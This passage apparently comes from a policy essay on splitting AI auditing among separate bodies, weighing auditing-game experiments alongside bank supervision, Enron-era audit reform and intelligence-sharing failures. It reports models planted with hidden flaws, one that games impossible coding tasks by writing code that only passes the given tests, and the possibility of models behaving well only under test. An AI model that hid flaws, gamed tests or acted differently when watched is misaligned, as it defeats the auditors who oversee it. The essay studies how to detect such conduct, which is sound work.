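*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors can use black-box tests on any model because the tests don't depend on its inner workings. This argument has also held up well. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training methods that left a quirk easiest to find with internal tools sometimes differed between base models, and they caution that a tool tested on one base model needs testing again on others. An interpretability body would therefore have to recheck its methods whenever a company changed its model's design.

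For now, a government that required an interpretability body to confirm every warning would probably suppress many correct warnings. It would do better to let that body raise its own concerns and give leads to the testers.

### Whether separate bodies would have made the same discoveries

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case where a single investigator agent needed two methods. The model it was auditing was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model. When it could also use a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asking the model about AI policy.

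If the work had been divided, the interpretability body would have had only a list of features, which would not have proved the bias because a model can have features about regulation simply from knowing what regulation is. To find the bias from this weak lead, the testers would have had to receive it and think it worth their time. A well-equipped testing body might not have needed the lead, however, because the agent found the same bias in 15 runs when it used prefilling or text completion with prompts from the second model.

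In another case, combining methods wasn't enough to expose a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. An interpretability specialist might have seen what the features implied. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may get better at using such tools, which would weaken this argument for specialists.

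Lamerton and Roger's results suggest a third pattern, in which one body uses another's evidence to decide what to test. The testers found nothing without the politician's name, which someone reading the training data could have learned. Separate bodies could have shared the name in a single message. The testers would then mostly have been confirming what the data suggested, which is still useful, because the presence of harmful training data doesn't prove that the model learned from it.

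Passing on findings can also lead the recipient to investigate less. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations produced by Petri, a program that tests models in many scenarios. The agent then questioned the model only about a third as often. It became better at spotting a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 successes in 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals (37, down from 60).

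Two separate investigators might have avoided that trade-off. If one had used conversation alone, the other had also had Petri's summaries, and their errors had been independent, at least one would have found the flaw about 85 per cent of the time, averaged over the two behaviours. The figure would have been about 73 per cent for two investigators using conversation alone and about 85 per cent for two who also had the summaries. For these behaviours, a second attempt with the better tool would therefore have helped about as much as an attempt with a different method.

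That calculation assumes a division of labour that the experiment didn't have. The same agent read the tool's results and questioned the model, without confidentiality rules or competing budgets, and no company was trying to influence the result. These studies vary what an investigator can see, but not who employs the investigator or whom it may talk to.

Researchers could measure the effect of dividing the work by giving the same models to single teams that have every method and to separate teams that split the methods and exchange only written reports. Both arrangements would need the same total time and computing power. The researchers would also have to include some models without flaws. Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection had a planted flaw, so an investigator who called every model flawed would always have been right.

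## Bank supervision and company audit: statistics and failure inquiries

Unlike the AI auditing games, American bank supervision allows a comparison between overseers who work for different bodies. State and federal examiners have long taken turns examining the same banks under the same rules, so researchers can see whether it matters which government sends the examiner.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

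An American bank gets its charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Each examination ends with a rating from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one in extreme danger. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

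Banks choose their supervisors by choosing their charters, so a supervisor with highly rated banks may be lenient or may have better banks. After the Riegle Act of 1994, however, state and federal examiners began taking turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for small banks, every 18 months. The schedule determined which examiner came next, regardless of the bank's condition.

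In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation between federal and state examiners to compare each bank's federal and state ratings, drawing on 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average, equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full point worse. The difference was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

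The paper describes federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. It counts 3,665 federal downgrades and 2,281 state downgrades, a ratio of 1.6. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the ratio is 2.2. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. The average rating therefore worsened after federal visits and partly recovered after state ones.

Banks also behaved differently depending on which supervisor examined them. After a federal examination they held slightly more capital, made slightly less profit and reported about 3 per cent more bad loans. The extra bad loans were probably old ones that federal examiners made the banks acknowledge, since an examination doesn't cause borrowers to default. Lending grew at the same rate under both supervisors, so stricter federal supervision did not visibly reduce credit, at least in the short run.

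Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination, much as plants in Gujarat could clean up for a visit they knew about. If this made the banks look better to federal examiners, the real difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

Several findings suggest that the states were too lenient, although a stricter examiner is not necessarily a better one. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank" (one rated 4 or 5) later.

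These are only correlations. A weak local economy could both ruin banks and make state examiners reluctant to downgrade them. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a causal reading would need further assumptions. They wrote in their 2013 manuscript that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the 2014 journal version they wrote only that it "may" do so. The banks were mostly small, with average assets of about $100 million at the start, and the sample left out any bank whose last rating was 3 or worse.

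Alternating a lenient examiner with a strict one might still be a sensible way to save money, as when patients usually see a nurse and occasionally a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern, because a nurse would not keep reversing the doctor's diagnosis. The states were also most lenient when the local economy was doing badly and banks most needed a thorough examination.

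Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that started to rotate with similar national banks and savings banks, from two years before the change to two years after. Relative to the comparison banks, the rotating banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points and they reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues assume that when both supervisors examined a bank, the stricter one's view prevailed. If so, the old arrangement worked like a one-report rule, and the rotation let the lenient supervisor decide half the time.

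The number of supervisors stayed the same, but they stopped examining the bank together because Congress wanted to reduce paperwork, and supervision became more lenient. Dividing AI auditing to avoid duplicated work would probably carry a similar risk.

Like the rechecks in Gujarat, the comparison works only because both examiners did the same job. If state examiners had looked only at management and federal examiners only at loans, nobody could have told whether a good management rating reflected a well-run bank or a lenient examiner.

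### Why the states were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners cared more about the local economy, lacked resources or were influenced by the banks, and found the strongest support for concern about the local economy. The gap was about 50 per cent wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 per cent wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. Closing or selling a local bank can reduce jobs and credit in the state, which matters less to a federal agency.

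States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found little evidence of regulatory capture. The gap did not vary with the number of officials convicted of corruption in a state or with rankings of the state's integrity laws. They also collected examiners' CVs from a networking website to test whether examiners went easy on possible future employers. States where more examiners later took jobs in finance were less lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were favoring future employers.

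These tests could miss a good deal of capture. Corruption convictions measure crime in state government generally, and banks can influence a supervisor without breaking the law. A state's average rate of job moves can't show whether the examiners who left had been lenient to the banks that hired them. Agarwal and colleagues also treat job moves as a sign of skill, reasoning that banks hire good examiners. If skilled examiners are both stricter and more employable, the hope of a job could make some of them more lenient without showing up in the averages.

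In an earlier abstract of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but in the 2013 manuscript they found no support for corruption as an explanation. The result may therefore depend on how researchers measure influence.

The gap was about 30 per cent wider for banks one standard deviation larger, which fits all the explanations. State departments charge larger banks higher fees, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. But larger banks also employ more people in the state and are harder to understand.

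Under Carpenter and Moss's narrow definition, protecting local jobs counts as capture only if the banks deliberately brought it about, though they benefit either way. An AI overseer whose government also wants a strong national AI industry could face the same temptation, especially when an important company is in trouble.

### Banks that change supervisor

Banks under the rotation could not choose which examiner came next, but a bank can change its supervisors by changing its charter, merging or moving. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Rosen and by Rezende suggesting that banks do this to find softer supervision. They also cite what the federal inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported about Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender. Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal supervisor of savings banks, in 2007, after its previous supervisors had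 begun to look harder at its property appraisals and had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage.

Some banks switch charters for reasons other than leniency. Large banks tend to prefer a national charter because it saves them from dealing with many states, and small banks often prefer a state charter because it costs less. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004. The large state-chartered banks would have had little reason to leave if leniency were all that mattered to them.

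The wider statistics are mixed. More new banks opened in, or moved to, states whose supervisors were lenient relative to the federal agencies, which suggests that some banks look for leniency. But when Agarwal and colleagues added banks that had changed charter to their sample, the gap between federal and state ratings stayed about the same, as long as they compared each bank with itself. They infer that banks did not usually move because of a recent change in their condition that their accounts did not show. This is weak reassurance, because most changes of supervisor in the larger sample probably still came from the rotation.

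Letting companies choose their overseer is different from dividing oversight, although critics of America's many bank supervisors often object to both at once. A government could split AI auditing among three bodies without letting companies choose any of them. It could also have one auditor do each whole audit and let companies choose from ten competing auditors. Only the second arrangement lets a company replace a strict overseer with a lenient one. It can also make overseers more lenient even if no company ever leaves them, because they depend on the fees and fear losing them.

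### Washington Mutual

OTS got most of its funding from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised. The largest was Washington Mutual (WaMu), which had over $300 billion in assets. Its closure on 25 September 2008 was the biggest bank failure in American history. The best account of WaMu's supervision is the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010).

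WaMu provided 12 to 15 per cent of OTS's fee income between 2003 and 2008, or about $32 million to $40 million a year at 2008 levels. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports a May 2007 email in which the head of OTS, John Reich, called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent".

OTS examined the bank, rated it and had primary responsibility for acting against it. The FDIC insured its deposits and had to judge how much risk the bank posed to the insurance fund. The FDIC could also examine the bank or act against it, but only after meeting certain conditions.

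OTS examined WaMu at length and knew about its lending problems. Its examiners spent about 17,800 hours on the 2003 examination and 31,500 on the one that began in January 2007. In 2005 WaMu decided to make more high-risk loans because they were more profitable. It often let borrowers state their incomes without proof, and in 2007 it had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. Between 2003 and 2008 OTS examiners recorded 545 findings, including repeated criticism of the bank's lending standards. OTS still rated the bank 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007, and relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems.

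| Period | FDIC's own risk grade (A to E) | OTS rating (1 to 5) | Enforcement over the bank's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to early 2004 | B | 2 | None |
| Mid-2004 to early 2007 | B/C | 2 | None |
| Mid to late 2007 | C | 2 | None |
| Early 2008 | D | 3 from 27 February | Resolution by WaMu's own board, 17 March |
| Mid-2008 to closure | E | 3, then 4 from 18 September | Informal agreement signed 7 September |

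The FDIC's growing concern did not affect WaMu's insurance premiums, because the rules based them on the OTS rating and the bank's capital, not on the FDIC's own risk grade. WaMu paid nothing from 2003 to 2006, when the law effectively barred the FDIC from charging any bank in the safest category. After that, old credits covered most of its premiums.

#### The dispute over access

Under a 2002 interagency agreement, the FDIC could send extra examiners only if it showed that WaMu posed a heightened risk or that its condition was getting materially worse. OTS decided whether the FDIC had shown this. A bank counted as a heightened risk if its rating was 3 or worse, or if it had too little capital. The inspectors general point out that this was circular, because the FDIC had to show that the bank was risky before it could get the access it needed to find out how risky the bank was.

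The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 OTS agreed but refused to let the FDIC review a sister company that made subprime loans. In September 2006 OTS refused altogether, arguing that the FDIC had not disagreed with any of OTS's findings. Two months later OTS relented, on condition that the FDIC sent all information requests through the OTS examiner in charge. In 2007 OTS admitted FDIC examiners but would not let them read the files on home loans, where the main problem lay.

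Better access might not have changed much, because the FDIC thought the rating of 2 was right and did not challenge it in any of those years. The loans were still performing, and FDIC examiners said later that nobody could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall. OTS's fee income gave it a motive for leniency. The FDIC had no such motive and stood to lose a great deal if the bank failed, yet both agencies treated a risk that had not yet produced losses as minor, a clear case of correlated error.

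#### From disagreement to action

An email of 8 May 2008 contained the first sign of disagreement about the rating. The FDIC thought WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital. On 11 August its regional office sent OTS a written case for a rating of 4, and on 28 August regional officials met but did not agree. On 8 September the FDIC took the matter to OTS headquarters, which replied that the regional offices should finish their discussions first. Two days later the FDIC told WaMu's new chief executive directly that it planned to rate the bank 4. OTS agreed to that rating on 18 September, a week before the bank closed.

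OTS was no quicker to act on its own conclusions. When it lowered the rating to 3 in February 2008, it asked WaMu's board to pass a resolution to deal with the problems. WaMu wrote the resolution itself, and the text covered only the bank's short-term need for cash. Two OTS regional managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but their director approved it. In June OTS told WaMu it would require a fuller agreement. WaMu pressed for delay and got OTS to drop an outside review of the board's performance. OTS didn't sign the agreement until 7 September.

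The FDIC had the legal power to act alone, but it would normally have had to write to OTS, wait 60 days and then win a vote of its own board, which included the director of OTS. FDIC officials briefly considered this and decided it would be easier to persuade OTS. In practice, the two agencies worked under something close to a unanimity rule.

The dates in the WaMu case support a narrower conclusion than that of Agarwal and colleagues, who present it as the clearest example of harm from inconsistent supervisors. Splitting the work did not hide the danger from OTS, the agency that could act, because its own examiners had documented it for years. The failure to act began inside OTS, and a single supervisor with the same fees and habits would probably have done no better. The second agency was a weak safeguard because it relied on OTS for access and could not easily act without it.

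The inspectors general say it is speculative to claim that earlier action would have saved the bank, but they believe forceful action in 2006 or 2007 might have reduced its losses. A Senate subcommittee reached similar conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*. Congress later abolished OTS, which merged into the supervisor of national banks in 2011.

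### Deference inside the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York shows that an overseer can become deferential even when no second agency obstructs it. Some of its supervisors had offices inside the large banks they oversaw. Beim (2014), a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate banking committee that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked him in 2009 for a study related to systemic risk. Beim and his colleagues interviewed people inside the New York Fed about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis.

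Many of them believed that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". As a result, supervisors were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners based at the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. They may have been partly right, since an examiner who needs explanations from busy bankers every day will get more of them by being pleasant. But reporting a serious fault could then damage the relationships the examiner relies on.

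CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) adds that examiners were demoralised when banks complained about them and senior managers gave them too little support. Some interviewees also blamed the deference on examiners' lack of seniority and training. These causes have little to do with how many agencies share the work, because an examiner without her managers' support is in a weak position even if her agency oversees the whole bank.

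One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from the report, and he refused.

The study is limited because it relied on interviews after a disaster, when people may have remembered more deference than they noticed at the time, and had no comparison group of supervisors based elsewhere. Still, employees had little to gain by criticising their own institution to a consultant it had hired.

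The WaMu and New York Fed cases suggest opposite risks for AI assessors. An assessor kept at a distance, as the FDIC was, may never read the files that matter, while one embedded in a company can read them but may gradually adopt the company's view of them. A possible remedy could be to combine resident assessors with a separate team that visits occasionally, has its own right to see the same files and can report without the residents' agreement. None of these inquiries tested that arrangement.

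### Britain's divided regulators

A single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, oversaw most of Britain's financial industry until April 2013, when the Financial Services Act 2012 split its work between two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Banks answer to both, while many smaller firms answer only to the Financial Conduct Authority.

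The 2012 Act anticipates some of the problems that OTS and the FDIC had. The two regulators must coordinate their work, keep a written agreement on who does what and review it at least once a year. But the duty to coordinate applies only as far as coordination fits each regulator's objectives and is worth the burden it creates.

The Act also settles some disagreements in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority needs the Conduct Authority's consent to authorise a new bank, so either can keep a bank out. But the Prudential Regulation Authority can also stop the Conduct Authority from taking an action that might threaten financial stability. Ranking the two bodies in law prevents a long dispute like the one over WaMu's rating. However, it also allows the higher-ranking body to put its own priorities ahead of a well-founded warning from the other, which would be serious if the higher-ranking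 body were under the industry's influence.

Britain's 2013 split is not good evidence that dividing supervision works. Britain changed its capital rules and much else about banking in the same years, so comparing bank failures before and after 2013 would not isolate the effect of the split.

### Company audit after Enron

Company audit has a different history. Its main reform separated auditing from the auditor's conflicting businesses but did not divide the audit itself. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after concealing debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it sometimes checked its own work.

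Andersen had some separation inside the firm. A central group of accounting specialists advised its audit teams on difficult questions, and one of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods. The Enron audit team overruled him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. His objections went no further because he could only advise colleagues whose income depended on the client.

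The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned audit firms from selling many other services, including bookkeeping, financial system design and internal auditing, to the listed companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The partners in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance director worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

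The Act moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. This weakened managers' influence over who examines their figures, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. One audit firm still examines all the accounts and signs a single opinion, so nobody has to combine the findings of separate bodies.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which several writers have proposed as a model for AI. Before then, large audit firms reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for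 their opinions, but they do not repeat whole audits. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of this, so an audit firm cannot reduce the PCAOB's income by objecting to an inspection.

Research offers only limited support for banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. Companies that bought financial systems or internal auditing from their auditors were not reliably more likely to need corrections, although the Act banned both services. Those that bought tax services were less likely to need them. There was some link between corrections and a mixed category of other services. An auditor who also does other work for a company may be more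 reluctant to criticise it but may also understand it better, and the two effects could cancel out.

The evidence on inspection is more encouraging. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning of possible failure from their new auditors. Some of the gain in audit quality may therefore have come from weak auditors leaving rather than from the remaining ones becoming more independent.

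Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, because some foreign governments refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because countries that refuse inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways.

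American audit firms, unlike the Gujarat auditors under the new rules, were still chosen and paid by their clients, but inspection seems to have improved their work. A government that can't change who pays AI assessors may therefore improve their audits somewhat by rechecking a sample, as long as companies and assessors can't keep the inspectors out.

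## Intelligence agencies: inquiries into divided collection and analysis

Intelligence agencies resemble AI auditors divided by method more closely than bank supervisors do, since bank supervisors mostly examine the same books in the same way. Governments have divided intelligence agencies largely by how they collect information, and someone else has to combine the results.

### Specialists and all-source analysts

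In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and breaks codes, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets satellite images, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources. All-source analysis combines findings from every collection method in one judgement. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, describes an early version. During the Second World War, the CIA's predecessor hired scholars to read spies' accounts, intercepted messages and foreign publications, and to write reports on conditions abroad.

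The division by method is incomplete. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, each collect and combine intelligence. Some offices specialise by subject instead. The Energy Department's intelligence office, for example, can call on the national laboratories for expertise in nuclear weapons.

Specialists can do things that generalists can't. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, early evidence pointed to Syria and later to Iran. FBI technicians sifted the wreckage with British colleagues and, with help from the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, identified a small fragment as part of a Libyan timing device. But the case doesn't show that the same people would have done worse inside one agency.

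Division also protects secrets, because an officer who never learns a source's name cannot sell it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of American agents, several of whom died as a result. His case is the closest parallel in intelligence to regulatory capture, because the government he was supposed to work against was paying him. Dividing information limits what such a person can reveal, but it would not stop him from withholding a finding that only he had.

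The FBI, which both pursued criminals and gathered intelligence inside the United States, illustrates a drawback of combining different kinds of work. It judged its offices by numbers of arrests, indictments and convictions, so a long intelligence investigation that might never lead to any of these did little for an agent's career. A 1998 plan made national security, including counterterrorism, the FBI's top priority. Two years later it still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism, and before the September 11 attacks it had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the country. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of work that is hard to measure.

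### The wall

The FBI's criminal investigators applied for ordinary warrants, while its intelligence investigators could apply to a special court, according to *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission. Congress created that court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, says Congress did so because the government had abused its power to conduct surveillance without warrants. Courts then interpreted the Act as allowing a search only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use intelligence warrants to avoid the normal requirements for criminal ones.

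The separation was therefore meant to protect people from their own government, but officials gradually applied it far more widely than the rules required. During the prosecution of Ames in 1994, officials in the Justice Department office that handled intelligence warrants worried that a judge might find prosecutors had been too closely involved, and the office's acting head began to restrict sharing on his own initiative. In July 1995 the Attorney General issued formal procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how it did so.

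The warrant office then made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the 1995 procedures did not give it that role, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it could not control the flow of information. The procedures did not cover sharing between FBI agents, but the FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end their careers. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not pass anything from an intelligence warrant to a colleague on a criminal case, even one in the same squad. Eventually many believed that the ban covered all intelligence, however the government had obtained it. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that people were routinely ignoring the intent of the procedures, but the practice continued.

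The Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence 'Wall'* reports that John Ashcroft, then Attorney General, called the wall "the single greatest structural cause" of the September 11 attacks. Grewe's study disputed his account. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study, the 1995 procedures did not apply to information from the CIA and NSA, which those agencies could have shared without any procedural obstacle. The 9/11 Commission considers the term "the wall" misleading because several separate barriers arose for different reasons.

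AI auditors could face the same problem if their confidentiality rules are unclear. Employees may lose their jobs for sharing too much but will probably never be reprimanded for sharing too little, so cautious people will interpret an unclear rule as a ban on sharing.

### The search for Khalid al-Mihdhar

The 9/11 Commission described how the CIA did not share what it knew about two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, and it knew that he had an American visa. In March it learned that al-Hazmi, his companion, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened the cable that reported this, but nobody acted on it. The CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa or put either man on the State Department's watchlist.

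A year later, a source whom the FBI and CIA shared said he was 90 per cent certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped to direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole*. Mihdhar had evidently been meeting someone involved in that attack. The CIA officer at the interview usually did not translate for the FBI agent who was also there, although they were friends, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the agent could not see.

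On 11 June 2001, people who together knew most of the story met in New York. An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed three of the photographs to agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. She had found NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents already knew about such a facility from an earlier case, so the link would have made them very interested in him. But the reports were marked not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission, so she did not mention them.

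A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. "Jane" said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar had left the United States in 2000. Two days after the meeting he received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

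These findings were complements, in Stephenson's sense, and the people who held them were in the same room. Regular meetings between AI auditors would therefore not be enough to combine their evidence. Auditors would also need clear permission to disclose what they knew, and someone with the authority to demand answers would have to be responsible for the whole question.

People on loan to another agency finally made the connection. "John", a CIA official working at the FBI, asked "Mary", an FBI analyst working at the CIA, to reread the old cables in her free time. On 21 August she found the one about Los Angeles and understood it immediately. The next day, immigration officials told her and "Jane" that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. "Jane" asked the FBI's New York office to look for him, but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days.

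One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help search for Mihdhar, but "Jane" told him the wall excluded him. She was mistaken, because he could have searched under the existing *Cole* case and the NSA had approved sharing its information with him. The job went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

The Commission believes a better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. The Commission knew which suspects had become hijackers, so the clues look more obvious in its account than they did among that summer's other reports. The division between agencies explains only part of the failure. "John" and a CIA colleague reread many of the cables in May 2001, including the information about the visa and Hazmi's flight, but neither tried to find out whether the men were in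 the United States. "John" said he was worrying only about Southeast Asia.

### Curveball

The agencies made the opposite error over Iraq. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of their views, which wrongly declared that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to President George W. Bush, explains how the agencies reached these conclusions.

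The biological claim depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who said Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the DIA's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

The DIA's officers did not try to find out whether Curveball was honest. They considered themselves a "conduit" and thought validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but could not confirm that he had been where he said he was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, investigations after the war showed he had not been in Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have worked on the weapons. Three AI auditors could make the same mistake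 with a company's description of an incident if each assumed one of the others had checked it.

Doubts about Curveball arose early, but agencies shared them only in part. In May 2000 an American official who met him reported that he seemed to have a hangover. In early 2001 the foreign intelligence service described him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, although it still believed much of what he said. The CIA's own weapons analysts heard all this and discounted it, and nobody passed the operational reports to analysts at other agencies.

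Another collection method, satellite imagery, had also produced contrary evidence by showing a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile factories took. Analysts set this aside because it did not fit the rest of his story, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. All-source analysis had brought the two kinds of evidence together, as it was meant to, but the analysts gave too much weight to the source who confirmed what they already believed.

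His claims also seemed to have independent support, because three other sources had each provided one report of mobile facilities. One of these sources came through an Iraqi exile group. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another source took back his story in 2003. The WMD Commission adds that repeated items in the President's daily intelligence briefing made claims seem corroborated even when the items came from the same source. Readers could therefore count one finding twice, as in the earlier arithmetic of pooled evidence.

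Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove doubtful material from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. By then, serious doubts about Curveball, an Iraqi informant, had surfaced in the CIA's operations branch, but nobody told Powell, who relied on Curveball's claims in the speech.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear claim depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, argued that they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The CIA told senior policymakers about the disagreement, and the estimate recorded it.

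| Agency | Likely use of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Centrifuges | Yes |
| NSA and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | No; at most a limited effort |

Energy had the better evidence. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A government laboratory found that tubes of that diameter could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one weapon a year. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a less precise version.

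The NSA and the imagery agency sided with the CIA at the meeting that settled the text, although their work intercepting messages and reading photographs gave them no special knowledge of centrifuges. Their agreement made the majority look larger without adding much evidence. The CIA also gained confidence from the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who made the decisive mistake of judging the tubes poorly suited to rockets. The two main Army rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Department of Energy had published them in an August 2001 report, but the analysts said they never received it.

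When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story. Even evidence against the centrifuge theory then seemed to support it. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, since every good result would then look like deception. They could guard against this by writing down beforehand what result would change their minds.

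The two Iraq cases suggest different remedies. Wider sharing would have let other agencies judge Curveball for themselves. In the dispute over the tubes, information had already been shared, at least among the agencies writing the estimate, but they lacked a way to give more weight to the people who understood the question and to test their claims before the majority prevailed. Simply deferring to specialists would not have worked, because the Army's analysts were specialists too. An obvious test was to compare the tubes with the rocket.

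Energy's analysts were right about the tubes, but they still accepted the majority's mistaken conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied on other evidence, including a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. A government that asked AI auditors only for a final verdict would miss this kind of disagreement over a specific piece of evidence.

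### Pressure from above

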